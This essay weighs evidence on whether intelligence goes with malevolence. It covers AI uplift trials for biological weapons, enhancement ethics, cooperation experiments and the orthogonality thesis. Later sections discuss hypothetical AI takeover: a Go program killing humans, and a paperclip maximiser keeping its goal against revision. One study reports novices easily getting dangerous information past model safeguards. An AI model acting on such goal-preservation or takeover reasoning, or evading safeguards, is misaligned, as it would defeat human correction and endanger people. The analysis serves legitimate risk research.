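The main test was whether people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference. In the cell culture task, keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

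The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The estimate is still evidence against a very large effect from these models on these tasks.

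The trial also offers a small test of the idea of rented intelligence. If AI could stand in for a user's own intelligence, reasoning ability should matter less with AI than without it. Participants took a test of non-verbal reasoning, and in the internet group those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95). In the AI group the odds ratio was 1.84, and Hong and colleagues found no sign of a real difference. AI seems to have helped strong and weak reasoners about equally, without closing the gap between them. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one task and the estimates are imprecise.

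The results are very different for work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also did better than experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that the experts had attempted. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

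The two studies used models from about the same time, so their results probably differ because the tasks did. A model can answer questions about an experiment, but it can't steady the user's hands or detect unhealthy cells without a picture. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices also struggle to recognise wrong answers. In the laboratory, the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and in the computer study, the models alone frequently did better than novices using them.

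Some researchers doubt that hands-on skill is much of a barrier. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* points to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. It argues that models can put into words much of what such projects require. The case shows that a determined individual can learn difficult practical work, but not how many others tried and failed. Making an explosive is also different from working with living cells.

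Newer models are more capable, but written tests no longer show by how much. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models now score close to the maximum on most published multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' for a 2026 model. Most of the evidence about newer models therefore comes from the companies that make them.

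In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The range that Hong and colleagues estimated includes a doubling but not a tripling, though the two estimates concern different tasks.

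Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, goes further. Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, though it says this is hard to establish with full confidence. It judges that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has extra safeguards that block such help. The full model is available only to selected partners, but Anthropic believes a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to it, for example by theft.

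The trials behind these judgements were small. In one, five teams of three wrote plans for a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in obtaining materials and in production. That fits the difficulty novices had in the laboratory.

In a separate exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, designed ways to protect a crop from disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists. AI may therefore reduce the advantage of specialists over other trained biologists. But all six biologists had doctorates, so we can learn little from the exercise about people without scientific training.

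Anthropic's chemical tests suggest that AI doesn't raise everyone to the same level. The model gave better help to users with more expertise, though non-experts also did significantly better than a group that had only the internet. If that pattern holds, AI may make both the virologist and the disturbed loner more dangerous while leaving the virologist well ahead. Some of the added risk would then come from people who were already able, a group much smaller than 80 million.

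### Would malevolent people use it?

Amodei says the best objection to his argument, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who want to hurt others may never use a model for an attack, even if it would be useful in principle. Most individual attackers are disturbed and behave unpredictably. Biological weapons might not appeal to them, since such weapons could infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people, and don't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent men. The work would also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. He notes that mass murderers tend to copy the methods of earlier ones. In the United States, for example, serial killing became less common and mass shootings more common without any change in technology to explain it.

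Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". A disturbed person's motives can change for any reason or none, and people have already used language models in attacks, though not biological ones. Ideological terrorists are often patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Sooner or later someone will probably want to kill as many people as possible, and even if that motive is extremely rare, it only has to arise once. Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, but he thinks the chances add up to a serious risk across millions of people and a few years.

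Small individual risks could add up across a large group. If, to use invented numbers, each of 80 million people had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, the chance of at least one attack within ten years would be about 55%. With 41,000 people and the same individual chance, it would be about 0.04%. This comparison overstates the difference between the groups, since a trained scientist would be much more likely to succeed than an amateur with a chatbot. Nobody knows the true individual chance for either group. If it were a thousand times lower for the 80 million, their ten-year risk would fall from 55% to less than 0.1%.

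The disagreement therefore depends largely on how rare and how persistent the motivated people are. The patient terrorists in Amodei's reply are probably far rarer than the disturbed loners in his original argument. Current AI systems also only partly make up for a lack of patience, because a user who gives up after a week gains little from even a perfect tutor. That could change as AI systems do more of the work themselves. Amodei expects future systems to carry out tasks lasting weeks without supervision, order materials and control laboratory equipment. A person using such a system would need much less persistence and practical skill.

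### Malevolent people in positions of power

So far the argument has concerned people who lack the means to do great harm, but a head of government already has them. A dictator doesn't need to understand biology or engineering, because he can give orders to people who do. His ability to do harm comes more from power than from intelligence, and power may be positively correlated with malevolence even if intelligence isn't.

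Althaus and co-authors argue that malevolent people are more likely than others to seek, gain and keep power. Studies link psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism to a stronger desire for power. Machiavellian people plan ahead and manipulate others, and narcissists often make a good first impression. Callous people may have more options because they have fewer moral limits. But narcissists often lose support once others get to know them, and impulsive people are more likely to end up in prison or homeless than in office.

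A long career in politics or business tends to filter out people who can't control themselves, but does much less to filter out those who are callous and patient. The malevolent people who reach the top may therefore be more disciplined than those in the general population, many of whom are less dangerous because they lack self-control.

Some direct evidence suggests that power attracts malevolent people. Althaus and co-authors cite a meta-analysis that estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5% among adults in general and 12.9% in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives. In another study, candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point measure of malevolence.

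Neither result is conclusive. The measured prevalence of psychopathy depends heavily on the test, and was only 1.2% in the general population when researchers used the standard checklist designed for prisons. Many managers supervise only a few people and have no power to cause a disaster. The German candidates differed from students in age and much else, and many candidates lose, so the comparison is better evidence about who seeks power than about who gets it. Althaus and co-authors say that much of their case is theoretical and that most of their data come from Western democracies. They suspect that some autocracies select leaders so strongly for malevolence that its rarity in the general population hardly matters.

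AI would help a malevolent ruler in a different way from a malevolent loner. The ruler can already hire experts, but he depends on soldiers, police and officials who may refuse to carry out his worst orders. Amodei expects AI to remove that limit, for example through autonomous weapons and automated surveillance. He says he is probably more worried about powerful actors using AI to seize power than about small groups using it for destruction. The number of malevolent rulers might not change, but each would need far fewer people to cooperate.

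## Would making people smarter make the world safer?

Drugs and genetic changes, like AI, might make ability more common, in their case by making people themselves more intelligent. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu concluded that such enhancement would endanger humanity unless people also became morally better.

### Persson and Savulescu's argument

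People with better memory and reasoning would make scientific discoveries sooner. Some of those discoveries would give small groups the means to kill on a vast scale, such as biological weapons. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to be depraved enough to use them. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* also includes the original argument's claim that irreversible destruction is much easier to cause than any good that could make up for it. So faster science raises the risk of catastrophe even if nearly everyone is decent.

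Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a bad lottery. According to Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), they thought it "almost crazy" to accept a 1% chance of losing everything for a 2% chance of a small gain. They believed that scientific progress gives people who already live well a slightly better life at a slightly higher risk of death. As a remedy, they proposed moral enhancement, the use of biomedical methods to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, but they admitted that finding effective methods would take much more research.

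Amodei worries that AI will give ability directly to malevolent people. In Persson and Savulescu's argument, the malevolent person need not become any smarter. A brilliant scientist with excellent values makes a discovery, other scientists make it easier to use, and a stranger turns it into a weapon. If we compare only the scientists, the more able ones add more to expected harm even though their values are sound, which fits the sufficiency claim. But the harm still requires someone with bad values, so the multiplier claim could hold for humanity as a whole even if it fails for individuals.

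### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this mechanism in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and states can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that some would choose destruction even at great cost to themselves.

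His best-known example is "easy nukes". A nuclear weapon needs materials that are very hard to produce, but the physicists who began the research could not have known this. If ordinary materials had been enough, their work would have let almost anyone destroy a city, even if the physicists themselves had been careful and kind.

Some of Bostrom's black balls could cause a catastrophe even if nobody wanted to kill anyone. One is a technology that gives millions of people a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is catastrophic, as in a more severe version of global warming. Another is an experiment with a hidden danger that accidentally causes a disaster. Stronger altruism might help with the first, but it would do little about the second if nobody could foresee the danger.

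Humanity's survival so far is evidence that "black balls", Bostrom's term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, are uncommon, but it doesn't show that there are none. More intelligent people would presumably invent all kinds of technology faster, including vaccines and better ways to detect attacks. Whether that makes the world safer depends largely on whether protection arrives before the weapon it protects against. Bostrom therefore favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which general intelligence enhancement would not do by itself.

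### Moral enhancement also needs science

Fenton mainly objects that nobody can develop moral enhancement without the scientific progress that Persson and Savulescu fear. Slowing science would delay moral enhancement and leave humanity exposed to the weapons it already has. She describes this as a "damned if you do, damned if you don't" dilemma.

Her objection succeeds only if enhancement shortens the dangerous period enough to outweigh the added risk per year, and nobody knows whether it would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year and that moral enhancement is 50 years away. The total risk before it arrives is about 4.9%. If smarter scientists halve the wait but raise the annual risk to 0.15%, the total falls to 3.7%. If they halve the wait but raise the annual risk to 0.3%, the total rises to 7.2%.

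The example also assumes that once moral enhancement exists, it removes the danger. But the few people who want to commit mass murder would be the least likely to volunteer for it. Fenton notes that Persson and Savulescu supported compulsory moral enhancement, which governments would have to enforce everywhere. *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) points out that the people designing such a programme would have the same moral defects as everyone else.

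Fenton also rejects the lottery comparison, because many people live with disease, disability or crop failure and could gain a lot from science. Failing to enhance intelligence could even be the greater threat to survival, since cleverer scientists and economists might solve climate change in time. That example is only partly convincing, because solving climate change also requires people to make sacrifices for strangers. Persson argues that common-sense morality evolved in small societies with primitive technology and that people now need stronger moral motivation. A cleverer population might need less altruism if it invented cheaper clean energy, but it might also find better excuses for leaving the sacrifices to others.

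### Can intelligence and morality be separated?

One of two further objections John Harris made in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) is that during a delay, people will die of diseases that smarter researchers could have cured. Among 8 billion people, an extra 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk equals 8 million expected deaths. A delay that avoided that much risk would therefore be worth up to 8 million lives, or more if the lives of future generations count. Persson and Savulescu could accept that people would die because of the delay and still think the risk worse.

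The other objection is that moral enhancement must largely consist of cognitive enhancement. Reasoning is part of moral competence, since a kind person who misunderstands a situation may do harm. But an extortionist also needs to understand people. The meta-analyses of personality found almost no relation between intelligence and either agreeableness or honesty, so general intelligence does not seem to be the part of moral competence that malevolent people lack.

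Carter and Gordon try to show that cognitive and moral enhancement can't be separated even as aims. They say that cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which requires wisdom as well as knowledge. In one example, Derek memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can't make sensible everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his mind is not flourishing. Most philosophers who write about wisdom also think that a wicked person cannot be wise. So anyone who aims at cognitive enhancement, properly understood, aims at moral improvement too. Carter and Gordon also argue that moral enhancement has a cognitive aim, because morality requires emotions such as gratitude and compassion, and these involve judgements.

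The first half of this argument depends on a generous definition of enhancement. A pill that doubled a bioterrorist's memory would not make him wise, so Carter and Gordon could say that it had not fully enhanced him, but it would still make him more dangerous. Persson and Savulescu are warning about the effects of such a pill, whatever we call it. The second half is more persuasive, but it shows only that moral improvement needs some kinds of thinking, not that better thinking in general brings moral improvement. Carter and Gordon are more convincing when they recommend judging each enhancement by its effects, such as whether it makes people treat each other better and whether it increases the risk of destructive technology.

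### Enhancing the researchers first

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose a two-stage way out of the dilemma. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would receive new cognitive enhancements. Once safe and effective moral enhancement existed, anyone could choose to have it, but only people who had accepted it could receive cognitive enhancement.

Gordon and Ragonese consider the possibility that one of the researchers is malevolent. They argue that a small, carefully chosen group is very unlikely to include anyone who wants to destroy humanity, and that psychological screening would reduce the risk further. However, the suspected anthrax attacker Bruce Ivins worked in biodefence, and skilled deceivers may pass a psychological test. Gordon and Ragonese also accept that the enhancements could leak to the public, but they think this risk is smaller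 than the risk of never developing moral enhancement.

A more serious problem is that the proposal's rules control who becomes more intelligent, but not who can use what intelligent people discover. If morally enhanced biologists publish a discovery that makes a dangerous virus easier to produce, a terrorist who has refused every enhancement can still read it. Even the first stage could produce dangerous knowledge, because a dictator might use research on making people more altruistic to make them more obedient. The proposal would also need controls on research and publication, and those would make it matter less who had been enhanced.

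### Do more intelligent groups cooperate better?

The philosophers in this debate mostly treat intelligence as a source of inventions. It could also make people better at living together, which would be a reason to expect a smarter world to be safer. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports a test of this idea with 792 people, mostly students at the University of Warwick. In the main comparison, participants took a test of non-verbal reasoning, and the researchers put higher and lower scorers in separate groups without telling them why. Two days later, the members of each group played games for money with one another.

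The most important game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Players then moved on to a new partner.

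Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but over the session the rate rose to between 80% and 90% in the more intelligent group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The less intelligent players were more likely to defect right after both partners had cooperated, which gained them 2 points at once but usually lost them much more later. In games without this temptation, the groups did about equally well once they had found a good arrangement.

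To see whether the more intelligent players were simply kinder, Proto and colleagues ran the same game with only a 50% chance of another round. The table shows the average points per match for a player who cooperates until betrayed and for one who always defects.

| Player's strategy | 75% chance of another round: partner cooperates until betrayed | 75% chance: partner always defects | 50% chance of another round: partner cooperates until betrayed | 50% chance: partner always defects |
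|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates until betrayed | 192 | 87 | 96 | 37 |
| Always defects | 125 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

Cooperating is worthwhile in long matches if more than about 16% of partners are willing to do the same, and in short matches if more than 38% are. In short matches, cooperation was low among both more and less intelligent players, except in one of the four sessions with more intelligent players. If people had cooperated out of kindness alone, they should have done so in short matches too.

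Other results also suggest that foresight and consistency mattered more than kindness. More and less intelligent players were equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, and the more intelligent players were at least as quick to punish defectors. Agreeable people, by contrast, cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the gap mostly disappeared as others gained experience.

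One finding does not fit this explanation. Proto and colleagues describe an experiment by Burks and colleagues (2009) in which people could send money to a partner, who could then send some back, and the game ended there. More intelligent people sent more. When deciding what to return, they gave more to generous partners and less to mean ones. Returning money earns nothing when there is no next round, so intelligence may go with some real concern for fairness, though it did not go with unconditional generosity.

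If more intelligent people cooperate better mainly because of foresight, the advantage should appear where partners will meet again and can retaliate, as in arms negotiations between states. More intelligent people should be no more restrained than others towards people who are too weak to retaliate or whom they will never meet again. Someone planning mass murder, and perhaps his own death, doesn't expect to deal with his victims again. Cooperation can also hurt outsiders. For example, companies that are good at resisting the short-term temptation to undercut each other will be good at fixing prices.

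### What happens when only some people are smarter?

In real life, people of different intelligence deal with each other. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied 214 people in Heidelberg, comparing groups that mixed higher and lower scorers on an intelligence test with groups that separated them. Mixed groups cooperated and earned more overall. In about the first half of the session, groups of lower scorers cooperated about 22% less often than mixed groups, and groups of higher scorers about 10% more often. Lower scorers therefore gained from mixing, while higher scorers lost. In mixed groups, higher scorers were also less willing to forgive a partner who had defected.

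Those players did not know one another's scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, revealed approximate scores to some of the 100 people who played the Prisoner's Dilemma. When players learned that their partner had scored lower, the odds that they would open by cooperating fell by more than 75%. They seem to have expected to earn more by defecting and found that they did not. They later returned to cooperating about as often as players who saw no scores.

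The stakes were small, the relationships were short, and most participants were probably students. Still, the results suggest that enhancing everyone would be safer than openly enhancing a few, at least while people learn what to expect from each other. In a laboratory, higher scorers who exploited their partners could learn within an hour that it didn't benefit them. An enhanced minority with real power over others might not learn this for years, and might in fact benefit from exploiting them.

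### Enhancing human intelligence to make AI safer

Some people now want to enhance human intelligence because they fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, could destroy humanity. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that people alive today can't work out how to build AGI that leads to a good future. It proposes creating many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above the average, a level that only about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. It advises against going further, because changing the process that creates human beings has many risks.

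The obvious objection to making people smarter is that they might build dangerous AI sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) addresses this objection, which several people had raised with its author, who had always assumed that more human brainpower was good. It argues that enhancement would reduce the risk from AGI, while the author's sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons why it might increase that risk. *New cause area*, which asks people to support work on enhancement, also defends the benefits but acknowledges uncertainty about them.

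Persson and Savulescu's argument applies especially strongly here, because the same ability can improve AI safety or AI capability. Which of these enhanced people would work on depends on their values, and on pay and prestige. Nobody can measure the character of people seven standard deviations above average intelligence, because there are none. If the weak correlations between intelligence and psychopathy held at that level, anywhere from about 2 to 24 in every 1,000 such people would be among the most malevolent 1% of humanity. This calculation goes far beyond the data, but it shows how little we can promise about their motives.

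Critics also say enhancement would come too late. Many proponents favour reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genes of future children. One commenter on *New cause area* points out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, while AGI might arrive within 15. Proponents reply that AGI may take longer, and that other methods, such as brain implants, could in theory work much faster. *New cause area* claims that having enhanced people in 40 years rather than 50 would reduce the risk to humanity's survival by perhaps a percentage point.

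That figure requires demanding assumptions. It would be about right if there were a 10% chance that AGI arrived during those ten years and enhanced people then cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If AGI arrived before the enhanced children grew up, they could neither prevent nor cause a disaster. The proposal therefore depends on AI development being slow, or on governments and companies slowing it down. *New cause area* gives a pause or slowdown higher priority than enhancement.

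## Does intelligence bring good values with it?

Evidence from people covers only the human range of intelligence, so philosophers have asked whether intelligence itself would lead beings smarter than any human to have good values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that it would not. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could, in principle, have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Someone saving for a house, for example, may want money only to buy the house.

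Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine that wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach could therefore be highly intelligent. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

### Possible combinations and likely ones

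The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI often slide from this modest claim to stronger ones. Some conclude that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. Others conclude that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated. Since only a tiny share of possible goals is compatible with human survival, they infer that a highly intelligent machine would almost certainly be a threat.

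The confusion seems to be common. The post's author ran a poll on what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about mere possibility. Both samples are tiny, and respondents may easily have read the options differently.

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with the claim that intelligence and good values are correlated. Suppose the correlation among AI systems were 0.5, which is stronger than any correlation between intelligence and character that the large studies of people have found. If both traits followed a normal curve, about 4% of the systems three standard deviations above average in intelligence would still have worse values than the average system. Highly intelligent systems would usually have good values, though ones with bad values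 would still be possible. Proving the orthogonality thesis would therefore not tell us what to expect from the next AI system.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination can be possible without being easy to build. He also says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. The forum post points out that this last remark is about likelihood and implies that intelligence and goals would be related in practice, though not in a comforting way.

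### Can reason choose final goals?

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A woman who believes that a glass contains poison will leave it alone if she wants to live, but the belief does not make her want to live. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including what people consider good, and still have counting grains of sand as its only goal.

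Bostrom draws on Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate people, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. A machine might also have nothing like human beliefs and desires and still be very good at steering events towards a goal.

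Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for the thesis by describing how someone could build such agents. He leaves out goals that are too complex to store and goals that concern the agent's own intelligence. In the classic design for a rational machine, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action a with the highest value of Σ P(o | a) U(o), summed over all possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and the utility function U(o) scores how much the agent wants that outcome. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and searches through more actions, but the formula doesn't limit which outcomes U can score highly. Similarly, a route planner finds the fastest road to a house equally well for an ambulance crew and a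 burglar.

Many systems, including human brains and neural networks, have no separate utility function that an engineer could replace. For these cases, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. An engineer connects it to an AI of human ability that has some goal G. This AI asks the oracle about each of its options and picks the one that serves G best. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G, whatever G is.

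A critic who replies that a sufficiently intelligent oracle would refuse to help with an evil plan must show that nobody could build an oracle without such scruples. Armstrong finds this implausible, because every superintelligent agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be strange if that skill worked only for certain goals. Someone who denies the thesis must also believe that a rich society devoted to building an intelligent machine with goal G would fail even with a million years to try.

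*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, a preprint, claims to refute the thesis. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Armstrong also uses and that would need unlimited computing power. AIXI can perform arbitrarily badly if the wrong abstract computer interprets its program. The preprint extends this point to all agents and argues that intelligence is fundamentally tied to embodiment. Even if that is right, it does not show that an agent's physical form restricts its goals. To defeat the oracle argument, a critic would have to show that no intelligent system, whatever its physical form, could serve certain goals.

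Armstrong's argument is strong as a claim about what could exist. He claims less for its practical use, since real developers will try to give their AIs a narrow range of goals and may or may not succeed. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

### Would a superintelligent machine discover morality?

Some philosophers think that morality is objective and that understanding it changes what a person wants. Intelligent people are better than others at discovering truths in physics, so a superintelligent machine might be better than anyone at discovering truths in ethics. If nobody can fully understand that cruelty is wrong without being motivated to avoid it, the machine would lose any wish to be cruel.

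Socrates argued that no one does wrong knowingly. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) summarises Immanuel Kant as holding that more rational beings understand morality better and are more strongly motivated to follow it. Hume denied this, and the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the contrast between them in a 2010 paper on superintelligent machines. If Kant was right, a sufficiently rational machine would be moral, whatever goal its developers had first given it. *The domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, applies this reasoning to Bostrom's thesis and concludes that if moral truths are self-motivating, a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence would be impossible.

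Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the hope that intelligence brings good values with it requires three contested claims all to be true. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The combination can't be more likely than the least likely of the three claims. For illustration, if each claim had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 12.5%, though the claims are probably related.

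Another reply, from Bostrom, is that even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be extremely clever at moving all his suffering to Tuesdays. This reply works because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. It leaves open whether anyone could build a machine that has the planning skill but lacks the understanding.

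Even if the Tall Order is true, humanity would be safe only if the objective morality favoured human survival. Häggström recalls a possibility that Bostrom raised in a later book. If the true morality consists of maximising pleasure, a superintelligent machine would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near the optimum, so the machine would kill everyone, and this would be morally right under that assumption.

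### Would it reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, can go with any goal. They object to how others use this claim to argue that AI threatens human existence. The usual argument has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon say the first premise concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. People with general intelligence can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a child may decide that losing would make for a nicer afternoon.

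Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved program for the board game Go. In stories about dangerous AI, such a program might realise that it could win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or by killing all humans. It must look beyond the board to think of these plans, so they ask why it would not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. A machine too narrow to have that thought should also be too narrow to take over the world. They still expect that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

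Häggström answers that the program could consider all these thoughts, but that intelligence also involves rejecting false ones. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program values only victories at Go, then by its own standard killing everyone would not be bad as long as the number of victories stayed the same, so it would reject the thought that it is. It could fully understand that people have a different standard and not care.

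The same reasoning explains why a machine might examine its final goal and keep it. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and which considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for choosing is the number of paperclips, and switching would usually lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. In his one exception, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first machine then switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

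This is a good answer for a machine with a single, stable final goal. But Häggström concedes that his argument is somewhat circular, because the possibility of such goals is part of the theory he is defending. He also says that people don't clearly understand their own final goals, if they have any, which is why they try out different aims and are open to influence. An AI system with similarly vague goals might well revise them on reflection, and Müller and Cannon's objection is a strong one against anyone who assumes that it couldn't.

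Revising goals may not improve them, however. A person who thinks hard about the purpose of life may join a charity or a violent cult. Häggström reports Armstrong's suggestion that goals might drift towards one of several stable end points, depending on where they start. Intelligence would then narrow the range of likely goals without guaranteeing good ones, and a system's starting values would matter a great deal.

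### From people to machines

Men with higher IQs have fewer criminal convictions, but this pattern may not extend to a machine far more intelligent than any human. Armstrong tentatively concludes that intelligence has little effect on ethics, because scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to the vindictive Isaac Newton and the murderer Ted Kaczynski. Memorable scientists are a poor sample, but large personality studies also found almost no relation between intelligence and kindness or honesty, which supports his view.

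The orthogonality thesis clearly holds for humans if it means only that a person can be highly intelligent and have bad values, because some very intelligent people are cruel. The stronger claim that intelligence and conduct are unrelated is roughly right for kindness but wrong for recorded crime.

Participants in online debates disagree about whether intelligent machines would have good values. Some accept that an intelligent system could in principle have any goal, but expect AI systems that "grow up" among people to acquire roughly human values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that an agent may be unable to understand social behaviour without developing some real sense of social responsibility. According to the post, psychopaths are not a counterexample, because their social instincts are weak but not entirely absent. The post offers this hypothesis only to show that a strong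 relationship between intelligence and values is conceivable.

Bostrom would not expect to learn much from human examples. He writes that all human minds form a small, tight cluster among the minds that could exist. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had the same structure and the same kinds of cells, even though the two people seem very different to us. Anything that intelligent people have in common may come from that shared biology. The forum post argues instead that if every known case of high intelligence has the same origin, perhaps nothing else can produce it. We have only one origin to study, so we can't determine from human evidence which view is right.

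The link between IQ and crime is especially hard to extend, because it probably owes a lot to punishment. Suppose that a theft brings a gain worth 10 and that getting caught costs 50. If p is the chance of getting caught, a purely selfish thief can expect

10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p

Suppose a selfish man would gain 10 from a theft if he got away with it and lose 50 if he were caught. At a 30% chance of getting caught, he would lose 8 on average, so foresight keeps him honest. If he becomes clever enough to cut the chance to 5%, he would gain 7 on average, and the same foresight leads him to steal. Theft becomes worthwhile for him when the chance falls below about 17%. Data from people who can't get below that level would show honesty rising with intelligence, but the trend would reverse once someone could. A machine might also have no career to lose and no fear of prison. Laboratory games in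 which cleverer players cooperated more also support this view, since most of the difference disappeared when partners were less likely to meet again.

The intelligent people in these studies also differ from machines in their upbringing. They spent years as children who depended on others, and parents, teachers and friends taught them which behavior others would tolerate. A machine has no such upbringing unless its developers find a substitute.

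### Do models trained on human text inherit human values?

Language models do have something like a substitute. Developers train them first on vast amounts of human writing and then, usually, on examples and ratings of good behaviour. This makes them much closer to people than a machine whose only goal is to count sand, so Bostrom's 2012 example of such a machine describes them poorly.

Bostrom thought that a detailed digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives, but warned that copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict text, including love letters, sermons and ransom notes. To predict all of these well, it has to learn how both kind and cruel people think. Training on human writing can therefore give a model detailed knowledge of human values without determining which of them it will act on. Armstrong points out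 that human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, so even a thoroughly human goal can be terrible.

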